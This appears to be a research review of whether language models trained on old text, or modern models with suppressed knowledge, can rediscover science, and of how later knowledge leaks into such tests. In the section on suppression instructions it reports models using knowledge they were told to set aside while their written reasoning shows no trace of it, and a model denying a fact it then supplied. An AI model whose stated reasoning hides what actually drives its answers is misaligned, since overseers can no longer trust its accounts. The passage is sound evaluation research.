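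The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Talkie averaged 1.14 and 1.61. Llama 3.1, a modern model trained on text about all these decades, stayed roughly level across them, as expected. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* and found that talkie's surprisal rose after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s. The rise may have been slow at first because of leaked knowledge about the 1930s and 1940s, but a model without leaks might show the same pattern, because the world of 1935 was still much like that of 1930.

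The test is good at showing that most later text is missing, but poor at showing that all of it is. If 100 events from one decade have an average surprise of 1.6 bits per byte and a leak halves the figure for one of them, the average falls only to 1.592. For example, the surprise of GPT-1900's base version rises from 1.46 to 2.04 after 1900, proportionally more than TypewriterLM's does after 1913. Yet its training data included some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, its maker's description of a sister model.

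A model's surprise at a phrase also depends as much on the wording as on what the model knows. In the largest of Kocur's Polish models, NKWD, the abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scores 8.17 bits per byte. The Polish for "second world war" scores 0.73, below the average for genuine period terms, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. A new theory written in old words would score similarly low.

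### Testing recall

In the other test, Luo and colleagues described an event to the model and asked what it was and when it happened. They left out descriptions that contained a year, then kept only the 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could identify and date. Gemini also marked the answers. The strict criterion requires the correct year and some correct information beyond what the question gave, while the relaxed one requires only the extra information. Correct answers about events after the cutoff count as leaks.

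| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, post-trained | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned on 287,860 pairs | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, post-trained | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
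| TIMECAPSULE | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The low figures for later events are weaker evidence against leaks than they appear, because these models recall little overall. TIMECAPSULE showed no leaks, but it also failed to date any event from its own period correctly. The talkie model scores 0.0% under the strict criterion, although its builders report that it contains details of the 1930s and 1940s.

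A rough correction is to divide the recall of later events by the recall of earlier ones. The fine-tuned TypewriterLM recalled one later event out of 1,168. If it recalls only 6.2% of the events that its corpus covers properly, one success suggests that about 16 events leaked, or 1.4% of the total. For talkie, the relaxed figures give 1.7%. These estimates are probably too low, since a corpus is likely to contain much less text about a leaked event than about one from its own period.

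After post-training, leaks in talkie tripled from 0.3% to 0.9%, but its recall of earlier events rose sixfold. Post-training most likely made the model better at answering questions in general, including questions about later events that had already leaked into pretraining, rather than introducing new leaks.

### One leaked sentence

Suppose a misdated yearbook in a corpus with a 1911 cutoff contains the sentence "Professor Einstein holds that bodies fall because matter bends space and time." A phrase filter would probably not flag it, since Einstein was already a professor by then. The sentence has no measurable effect on average surprise over two thousand events. In the recall test, it could affect at most one question, which a model like TypewriterLM would probably fail even if its corpus had covered the subject thoroughly.

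In a test of discovery, the same sentence could decide the result. It directs the model to the geometry of curved spacetime, a step Einstein took only in 1912, even though it doesn't contain the field equations. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes breaking a model's reasoning into separate claims, dating the source of each, and measuring how much those from after the cutoff influence the answer, instead of only counting them.

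A discovery test is also much more likely than a recall test to elicit something the model has only weakly memorized. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), citing earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, reports that models memorize more when they are larger, when the training text contains more copies of a passage, and when the prompt is longer. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a sentence that occurs once in its training text when asked a short question. But a discovery test may give the model pages of relevant physics and many attempts. If the leaked idea appears in one answer out of 500, a single question will miss it 99.8% of the time, while 1,000 attempts have an 86% chance of producing it at least once. A larger model trained on the same corpus might produce it more often.

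The 1.4% estimate is also for an average event on a timeline. Later writers mention general relativity far more often than most of those events, so it is more likely to have entered the corpus. A tester who has chosen the target can at least search the corpus for every wording of that idea they can think of, and have a physicist read the matching passages. This is much less work than certifying 54 billion tokens, though it would miss any wording nobody thought of.

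## What have models trained only on old text rediscovered?

Models trained only on old text have rediscovered very little so far. As of early December 2026, the only published attempt to get twentieth-century physics out of such a model seems to be Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026). His model, GPT-1900, wrote a few sentences that resemble the ideas of Planck and Einstein, but Hla doubts that it understood them. Levine and colleagues suggest other targets for a model like talkie, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they report no attempt at either.

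### Machina Mirabilis

Hla trained GPT-1900 from scratch on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters, a quarter as many as talkie. He then continued its pretraining on about 2,600 physics texts and fine-tuned it on about 53,000 pairs of instructions and answers generated with a modern model. Finally, he used reinforcement learning, with a modern model judging GPT-1900's answers to physics problems.

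The tests cover four topics. The prompts present observations that conflict with nineteenth-century physics, and the model has to work out what they mean. The difficulty behind each topic, and the historical way out of it, were roughly these:

| Topic | Difficulty for the old physics | Historical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-body radiation | In theory a hot body should radiate without limit at high frequencies, but the measured radiation falls off | Matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts |
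| Photoelectric effect | Brighter light frees more electrons from a metal but does not make them faster | Light itself carries energy in packets |
| Special relativity | Experiments find no effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light | Observers in relative motion measure different times and lengths |
| General relativity | All bodies fall with the same acceleration, and Newton's theory gives no reason for it | Gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and gravity is the curvature of spacetime |

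(Physicists made some of the photoelectric observations only after 1900.)

In its best answers, GPT-1900 wrote that light is made up of definite quantities of energy and suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla thinks the model is too small for real reasoning and sees at most glimpses of intuition in these answers.

The sentence about light is also less modern than it sounds. Newton had argued two centuries earlier that light consists of particles, and the old physics books used to train a model probably describe that theory many times. Einstein's new claim in 1905 was that the energy of each packet is proportional to the light's frequency, which is why dim violet light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light frees none. An answer that leaves out frequency does not explain the experiment. The equivalence of gravity and acceleration, likewise, was only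 the starting point of Einstein's theory of gravity.

Before post-training, Hla checked whether the model favoured the correct concepts or the classical ones. It favoured the classical ones, as a model that had learned the physics of 1900 should. This is mild evidence against a large leak in the pretraining text, because a model that had read a lot of quantum theory would probably have favoured the correct concepts. But it also suggests that the later stages, which involved modern models, contributed substantially to the correct answers.

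A judge can have this effect just by preferring some answers to others, as in the earlier example of Mercury's orbit. Suppose the model mentions definite quantities of energy in one answer out of 500 and talks about the ether in the other 499. If a judge that knows quantum theory scores the one answer higher, enough training can make it the usual answer. The model wrote that answer, but the judge selected it, and a physicist in 1900 had no such judge. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, the model was rewarded for physics reasoning rather than for following instructions, as talkie was, so hindsight could enter much more directly.

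Hla has also built a stricter version. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a separate training sequence that starts from a base model without the later text found in his standard one, then continues with physics texts he filtered for anachronisms. This addresses leakage in pretraining, but the sequence still ends with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

### School science and period prose

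GPT-1900 is too weak on ordinary tests to be expected to make a discovery. In Hla's own comparison, training on pre-1900 text gave an average benchmark score of 0.140, compared with 0.260 for modern web text. GPT-1900 was also trained on little text for its size, about 7 tokens per parameter in the first stage of pretraining. Talkie had 20, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. GPT-1900 can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the problem and the answer together must fit in roughly 1,500 words.

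Luo and colleagues tested several models trained only on old text, and two modern ones, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Two sets covered grade-school science, and the third required choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday activity. Random guessing would get about 25% of the answers right.

| Base model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier science | Harder science | Continuations |
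|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder science questions. Talkie did better than GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, but Talkie has eight times as many parameters.

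These scores show that the base version of Hla's model can't do school science. Yet after post-training on physics, the model's best answers included a sentence that a generous examiner might accept as the idea of the light quantum. With such an examiner, an incapable model could be much more likely to pass than the 1% in the earlier example, even if the pretraining text contained no leak. The test would have to ask for more than a sentence, such as the relation between energy and frequency and a prediction that follows from it.

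Some of the handicap comes from the modern English of the questions. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite 2,048 continuation questions about fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. "Baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie scored 52.3% on the rewritten questions, almost as much as Qwen3-4B and well above GPT-2 XL's 41.2%. Testers who give a history-limited model physics problems in the style of a modern textbook are therefore probably underestimating it.

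### Talkie and its modern twin

To separate the effect of old text from differences in model size and design, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, but trained it on modern web pages. Talkie did about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy. It did clearly worse on knowledge, though removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

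The other half is a real handicap, which Levine and colleagues suspect comes from the subjects that old publications covered and from poor text recognition. In their text-recognition experiment, cleaned machine transcriptions were about 70% as useful for training as human ones, averaged over 63 tests. At that rate, talkie's 260 billion tokens are as useful as roughly 180 billion well-transcribed ones.

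Text-recognition errors probably do more damage to physics than to novels. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, stray carets and quotation marks are scattered through the description of the Emerald City, but a reader can still guess most of the words. A reader can't guess a lost exponent. If a program turns r² into r2 or drops the 2, the equation is no longer Newton's law of gravity. Ordinary recognition programs also have trouble with any layout more complicated than plain text. Kocur found that recognition had completely lost the text's structure in nearly half of a hand-corrected sample of his Polish material. A model might be trained on hundreds of old physics books processed this way, with very few intact equations among them.

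### Learning to program from examples

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. They used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

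This is a much cleaner test than one on relativity, because a misdated yearbook from 1935 could reveal curved spacetime but not Python. A program can also check each answer by running it, so no judge has to decide whether the model has understood anything.

The models trained on old text did far worse than modern models of the same design, which had seen plenty of code on the web, but they improved slowly with more training computation. Their correct programs were all either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to the examples in the prompt. In the best case that Levine and colleagues show, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers take this to suggest that the model understood inverse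 functions.

It may be, but 100 attempts is a lot. A model that gets a problem right only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. The model also didn't have to work out which of its programs was correct, because the test did that. Someone who proposes a new theory of gravity has no such check and may have to wait years for an eclipse to test it.

### Recognizing period writing and producing it

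History-limited models are much better at recognizing a good answer than at writing one, which is what rediscovery requires. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. For some questions, the model has to fill a gap in a passage, and for others it has to state facts or draw conclusions from given information. For the hardest, it has to write a new passage from a particular point of view, such as what an Indian nationalist historian might have written in 1922 about Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India.

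In the recognition test, Underwood and colleagues calculated the probability that a model assigned to the genuine period answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model did best of the seven tested, giving the genuine answer the highest probability in 39.5% of the gap-filling questions, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin and 10.8% for a modern model with 72 billion parameters. Modern models can do worse than chance because they tend to assign higher probabilities to modern wording.

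When the models had to write their own answers, the order reversed. A modern model compared the answers with genuine ones and scored them out of 100:

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

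Talkie beat GPT-4o at writing passages but was far behind the 2026 models at everything. It was worse than GPT-6 Astra even at sounding old. Its passages read on average as about 13 years too modern for the date in the question, compared with only 4 years for Astra's. Part of the problem is talkie's limited post-training. Underwood and colleagues think it has difficulty following instructions as complicated as those for filling a gap.

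Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that are trained on later history and can reflect on it, rather than from models trained without it. That is plausible for conversation, but a test of discovery requires a model without that later knowledge. For now, Evans's proposal to calculate the probability a model assigns to Einstein's next paper makes better use of history-limited models than Hassabis's proposal does, because it requires only predicting text, the task at which they lead. It still measures forecasting, though, and a low probability might only mean that Einstein's writing was unusual.

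### Plans for larger models

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger model, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. In September their project page still listed it as a next step, and Yakura and colleagues were describing talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. No larger successor appears to have come out by early December. Yakura and colleagues found talkie less able than modern models to stay coherent over a long conversation, so they built their experiment around short tasks. The model would have the same problem with a derivation in physics.

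Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. Wilkowski (2026) writes in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that large enough historical datasets are still not available. Both can be right, because Wilkowski means data that are ready to use, and much of the trillion tokens would first need better transcription.

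Other builders have mostly had aims other than rediscovery. Kocur's Polish models, the largest with 349 million parameters, are meant for studying period language, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs.

### What the failures show about frontier systems

A failure by GPT-1900 is almost no evidence about the largest current systems. The test has very little power with a model this weak, and frontier systems differ from it in size, in the amount and quality of their training text, and in the amount of reinforcement learning. The refutation of Erdős's conjecture is better evidence of what frontier systems can do.

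Testers could find out how much of a failure comes from general weakness by giving the same problem to a similar model that has read the answer. Talkie's twin has probably seen many explanations of relativity. If it can't explain why a person in a closed elevator cannot tell gravity from acceleration, then talkie's failure to do so has no bearing on discovery. Hla has released a model that could serve the same purpose for black-body radiation. Its training text runs to 1905, and according to *GPT-1905*, his description of it, it knows Planck's early work but has never heard of special relativity or the photon. If GPT-1905 can't use Planck's idea to explain the radiation of a hot body, nobody should blame GPT-1900 for not inventing it. (Part of its text comes from the Harvard collection whose dates misled Luo and colleagues, so its ignorance of special relativity would need checking too.)

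Testing models of several sizes would be more informative than testing any single one. The Python results already cover several sizes, and scores rise slowly with size. If partial success on physics problems rose similarly, that would allow a cautious guess about larger models. If it stayed at zero while language and numeracy improved, that would give some support to Zahavy's view that language models lack a particular ability and not just size.

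But the series would have to stop well short of the frontier. Evans estimated that a state-of-the-art vintage model might need 50 trillion words, and the trillion or so tokens that Levine and colleagues hope to collect would be only a few percent of that. Their estimate covers text through the end of 1930, so a model with a 1911 cutoff would have less. Unless developers find ways to train models on much less text, or make up the difference with synthetic text as Evans suggests, a model with no knowledge of general relativity will be much weaker than the systems people most want to test.

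## Can a modern model be kept from using what it already knows?

History-limited models are too weak for most tests of discovery, so many testers take a strong model, which has already been trained on the answers, and try to suppress that knowledge. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from forecasting and finance, where testers can compare a model's results on events before its knowledge cutoff with its results on later ones.

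### Instructions to ignore later events

The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt to use only what people knew before a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o and two other large models. When a question asked directly for a fact that had changed, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They did so about 70% of the time for words whose meaning had changed, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as of 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 hadn't happened yet.

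A discovery test is most like the indirect case. A model told to reason as if it were 1911 can easily avoid naming general relativity and still pick the line of reasoning that leads to it.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 71% and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains from prompts built around recall, again mostly on indirect questions. But these scores only measure whether a model gives the answer someone at the time would have given, which it can do by recalling the pandemic and then leaving it out of its answer.

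Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured whether the suppressed knowledge still helped. They gave nine models questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. About 200 were settled before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and about 275 after the latest. The prompt told every model to use only knowledge from before 2023, so the models had to simulate ignorance of outcomes in the first group but could not have known those in the second. The researchers graded the forecasts by Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

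The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the models' scores on the two groups of questions. If it had worked fully, they would have scored about the same on both. The earlier questions were not much easier, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the later ones. Questions from the last months of 2024 gave a more direct comparison, because they fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen.

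The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavy news coverage makes an outcome harder to suppress. If so, relativity would be a particularly poor choice for this kind of test, because few discoveries have been written about more.

A model that doesn't mention a fact may still use it. When reasoning models reasoned step by step under the instruction, 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Yet the gap between their scores on the two groups was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. One Gemini model was asked for the probability that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It cited a historical rate of 10–20% and answered 4%. The low figure was justified, but the reasoning doesn't show whether the model's knowledge of the outcome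 had lowered it.

Nor is a model's denial good evidence that it doesn't know something. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (They concede that this may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.)

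An instruction about dates also assumes that the model can tell the order of events. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 could sort events that it could date correctly individually. It sorted five events correctly in only 45% of trials, and 20 events in none. GPT-5 made no mistakes when it had enough time to reason. Strong models can therefore probably work out which facts come after the cutoff, but that doesn't stop those facts from influencing their answers.

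### Masking names

Another approach is to remove the names by which a model might recognize an event. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares, and simulated trades based on its answers. They then replaced each company's name with "Blahblahblah", along with the names of its products, because a headline about a new iPhone would reveal that the company was Apple, and repeated the test.

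Masking company names in headlines from the model's training period raised the average daily return from 0.25% to 0.31% on one set of headlines and from 0.11% to 0.14% on another, even though the model could no longer recall what the shares did next. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to distraction, meaning that general knowledge about a company interferes with reading the headline. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for 160 billion dollars, GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan, but called the masked version good. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first. The deal collapsed six months later, and the model may have learned about that in training. If that knowledge caused the negative answer, hindsight made the short-term forecast worse.

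The result shows only that distraction hurt performance more than look-ahead helped it. Both effects could have been large, so the result doesn't show that look-ahead bias was small.

Masking also removes some of a headline's meaning. In the first set of headlines, among those from after GPT-3.5's training data ended, the model misjudged 37% of the masked versions and 23% of the originals. Hindsight can't explain that difference. Glasserman and Lin had already rejected a standard name-recognition program because it often deleted important content.

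Even careful masking leaves clues. One headline with both "Microsoft" and "Xbox" masked still named the game Halo Infinite. Long documents contain many more clues, and Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman cite two studies that found evidence of models working out what had been masked in them. In physics, the problem itself may be the clue. An unnamed planet whose orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts is plainly Mercury, but a tester who removes the number also removes the evidence that the new theory has to explain.

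### Subtracting the memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leave the text alone and change the model's output probabilities. A standard formula computes these probabilities from scores, one for each possible token. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model twice. One run gets the financial data for the day. The other gets no data, only the company, the date and a prompt designed to bring out whatever the model remembers. FinCAD then combines the two:

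adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose that, when given the data, the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1, which makes "buy" 73% likely if these are the only options. From memory alone, it scores "buy" at 3 and "sell" at 0. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the two options become equally likely.

The strength α varies with the company and the date. FinCAD has the model complete a sentence about whether the share price rose or fell after that date. If the model is more confident than usual for that company, FinCAD treats the extra confidence as a sign of memory and raises α. If it is less confident than usual, α is zero. The comparison is meant to separate knowledge of what happened at a particular time from a general belief that, say, Nvidia is a strong company.

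With Qwen2.5-14B, FinCAD reduced the simulated trading results for 2010–2020 by an average of 45% across five famous technology shares. Trading Nvidia with a starting $100,000 produced $1.09 million without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, FinCAD left the results for three of the five shares unchanged and slightly improved the other two.

A lower profit does not prove that FinCAD removed hindsight, because making the model trade badly would lower it too. Buying and holding Nvidia would have ended with 1.38 million, more than the model earned even with its supposed memory. A comparison of eleven models trading an S&P 500 fund gives better evidence. Without correction, the correlation between their rankings for 2010–2020 and for 2025 was 0.779, where 1 would mean the same order. FinCAD raised it to 0.846, while masking names lowered it to 0.547 and a stricter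 instruction lowered it to 0.482. This is encouraging, but it rests on eleven small models, one later year and one run per condition. FinCAD can also harm other abilities. At a fixed strength, one of five models lost 21 percentage points on school mathematics problems.

FinCAD has another problem in a test of discovery, where the right answer is also the one the model remembers. If a model derived Einstein's equations from the physics of 1911, FinCAD would lower their probability whenever the memory prompt made them more likely than the derivation did.

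### Checking each claim's date

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* describes TimeSPEC, a system for preventing leaks. A model first searches for documents from before the as-of date and drafts a forecast with its reasons. A supervising model then looks up when each claim in those reasons became public. If any became public after the as-of date, the system searches again, writes new reasons and checks those too. It then produces the final forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

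On 1,942 forecasting questions resolved before the models' cutoffs, TimeSPEC cut the leaked share of the reasoning that drove the forecasts. With Qwen3.5-35B, this share was 5.2% when the prompt only stated a date limit, 13.1% when the model could also use a date-limited search, and 1.8% with TimeSPEC. Accuracy, measured as 1 minus the Brier score, was 80.5%, 85.4% and 83.9%, respectively.

The paper's most leak-prone task was to rank groups of five shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, using only what people knew at the start. Nobody could have foreseen the pandemic, so good rankings are suspicious. The average correlation with the true order fell from about 0.41 with a date instruction to 0.23 with TimeSPEC. Even with TimeSPEC, 12.2% of the reasoning behind the rankings was still leaked, so the paper is too generous in describing the result as what an honest analyst could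 have produced before the pandemic. For Supreme Court decisions, which depend largely on old precedents, performance hardly changed.

TimeSPEC can check only the reasons a model writes down, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that a model's written reasons can be free of later knowledge even when its answer relies on it. The model that makes the final forecast still has all its later knowledge in its weights, which the TimeSPEC paper acknowledges by calling that knowledge "blocked" rather than "removed".

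TimeSPEC's definition also creates a difficulty specific to discovery. It dates a claim to the moment when people first knew it or could have derived it from what they knew. This is sensible for a claim about a company's profits. But if general relativity was derivable from the physics of 1911, the supervisor should approve it, and whether it was derivable is close to the question the test is meant to answer.

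### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces certain knowledge. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it for a test much like Hassabis's, with algorithms in place of relativity. The 20 algorithms included Euclid's for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, Dijkstra's for finding the shortest route through a network and Strassen's for multiplying matrices. They applied unlearning to three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, one algorithm at a time, then gave the models programming problems that called for the unlearned algorithm.

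Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 examples of not knowing the algorithm. To make these, they replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recorded the model's reply and put the name back. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 16 answers to a question about the algorithm and a judge model gives each answer 1 if it is readable and reveals nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training favours the answers that score above the group's average. To protect other abilities, the training objective also rewards the model for reproducing its original answers to unrelated mathematics and coding questions, and penalizes large departures from the starting model.

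Afterwards, 90–96% of the models' answers to test questions about the algorithms showed no knowledge of them. Each model then had 128 trials per algorithm at each of three hint levels, with up to 20 rounds of feedback per trial. A program passed if it gave correct results within a time limit chosen to rule out slower methods.

Without a hint, the model was given only the problem and the required speed. The general hint for Dijkstra's algorithm was to keep choosing the unvisited point that seems closest to the start and use it to update the distances to its neighbours. The step-by-step hint described the whole procedure in words. The table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, how many of the 20 algorithms the model produced at least once.

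| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% (19) | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% (17) | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% (20) | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

There were nine algorithms that no model recovered without a hint. Most were difficult, but one was a few-line procedure for finding the item that makes up more than half of a list.

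Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate without hints as an approximate upper bound for a model never trained on the algorithm. Unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm, which can only raise the success rate. The models also retained information about related algorithms. After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, a model still retained the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which solves the same problem more slowly and updates distances in much the same way.

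The argument fails if unlearning also damages the skills needed to reinvent the algorithm, and there are good reasons to think it does. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge's instructions were to count any correct statement of the core mechanism as knowledge, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. The training questions included how to solve the shortest path problem, so the training penalized the model for doing what the test later required. In one failed run, the model considered processing the points in order of their current distance, which is Dijkstra's idea, but dropped it, writing "But that's for Prim's algorithm."

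Zhao and colleagues reply that the step-by-step hints restored most of the lost performance, so the models could still write the programs. But writing a program from hints is different from inventing the algorithm. Unlearning also did some general damage. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 68.0%, and after it unlearned one text-compression algorithm it scored 45.6%.

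So a success may come from leftover knowledge, and a failure from damage done by the unlearning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work retrain models without the target algorithm. Doing this with a small model would show how large the two errors are. Unlearning general relativity would be much harder than unlearning an algorithm, because the tester would also have to remove everything later derived from it, from black holes to the clock corrections in satellite navigation.

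In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues prevented models from generating the tokens that begin algorithm names, without changing the weights. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four models. When "Dijkstra" was blocked, one model wrote "Dijsktra" and "DJikstra", so the researchers had to block those as well. The drop in success rates suggests that the models often retrieve an algorithm by its name instead of working it out. Some of the drop may have come from disrupting the models' output more generally, since the blocked tokens included a plain capital D, and scores on general coding problems also fell by 3.7 points.

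### Date-limited web search

Suppressing a model's knowledge does little good if a search tool then supplies the answer. Forecasting tests often let the model search the web with a date filter, such as Google's option to show only pages from before a given day. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, searched for pages from before each question opened, collected about 100 per question, and had a language model check them for later information.

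| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with a major leak on at least one page | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with the answer on at least one page | 41% | 55% |

Later content passes the filters in several ways. A site may keep updating a page under its original date, as with a missile launch database dated 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. An old article may carry a sidebar of new headlines, as when a 2016 article on North Korea appeared beside a report of a December 2023 missile launch that revealed the answer to the question. A page's stated date may also be wrong, so checking it again doesn't help. Even an omission can reveal the outcome. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and included no war showed the model that there had been none by 2024.

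El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which the search had returned the answer. It scored 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most (lower is better). The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because they chose these 93 for their leaks. Leaks were also more common for older dates: 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

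*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* reports independent evidence from TimeSPEC's tests. The outcomes of the 827 test questions came after every model's cutoff, so the models could not have remembered the answers. But when the models used a date-limited search, 17–19% of the reasoning behind their forecasts drew on information from after the as-of date.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of web pages saved before the outcome. This keeps out later updates and new sidebars, but not a subtler leak that Paleka and colleagues describe. A search engine ranks old pages with software that has learned from later events. When they searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, though few people outside the field had heard of it before the pandemic. Even if each page is old, the selection reflects what became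 important later. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts or with older software, and accept that the results may be much worse.

A tester who gave a model a searchable library of physics up to 1911 would face the same problem. A modern search tool might well return Bernhard Riemann's 1854 lecture on curved space for a query about gravity, because many later texts mention the two together. Even if every document were authentic and correctly dated, the ranking would still point the model towards Einstein's theory.

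## How can the task and the grading give the answer away?

Even if the model and its library contain no later knowledge, the tester knows the answer when deciding what to ask, which facts to include and whether the reply counts as the discovery. This problem is older than language models. From the late 1970s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote a series of programs called BACON that rediscovered scientific laws from tables of numbers. The programs had no training text that could leak later knowledge, but critics still accused their makers of hindsight.

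### Kepler's third law from two columns

Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619, relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. D³/P² is the same for every planet. The first BACON program received D and P for three invented planets and applied a few simple rules. It divided one quantity by another if the two rose together, multiplied them if one rose as the other fell, and reported a result as a law if it was the same in every row.

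| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

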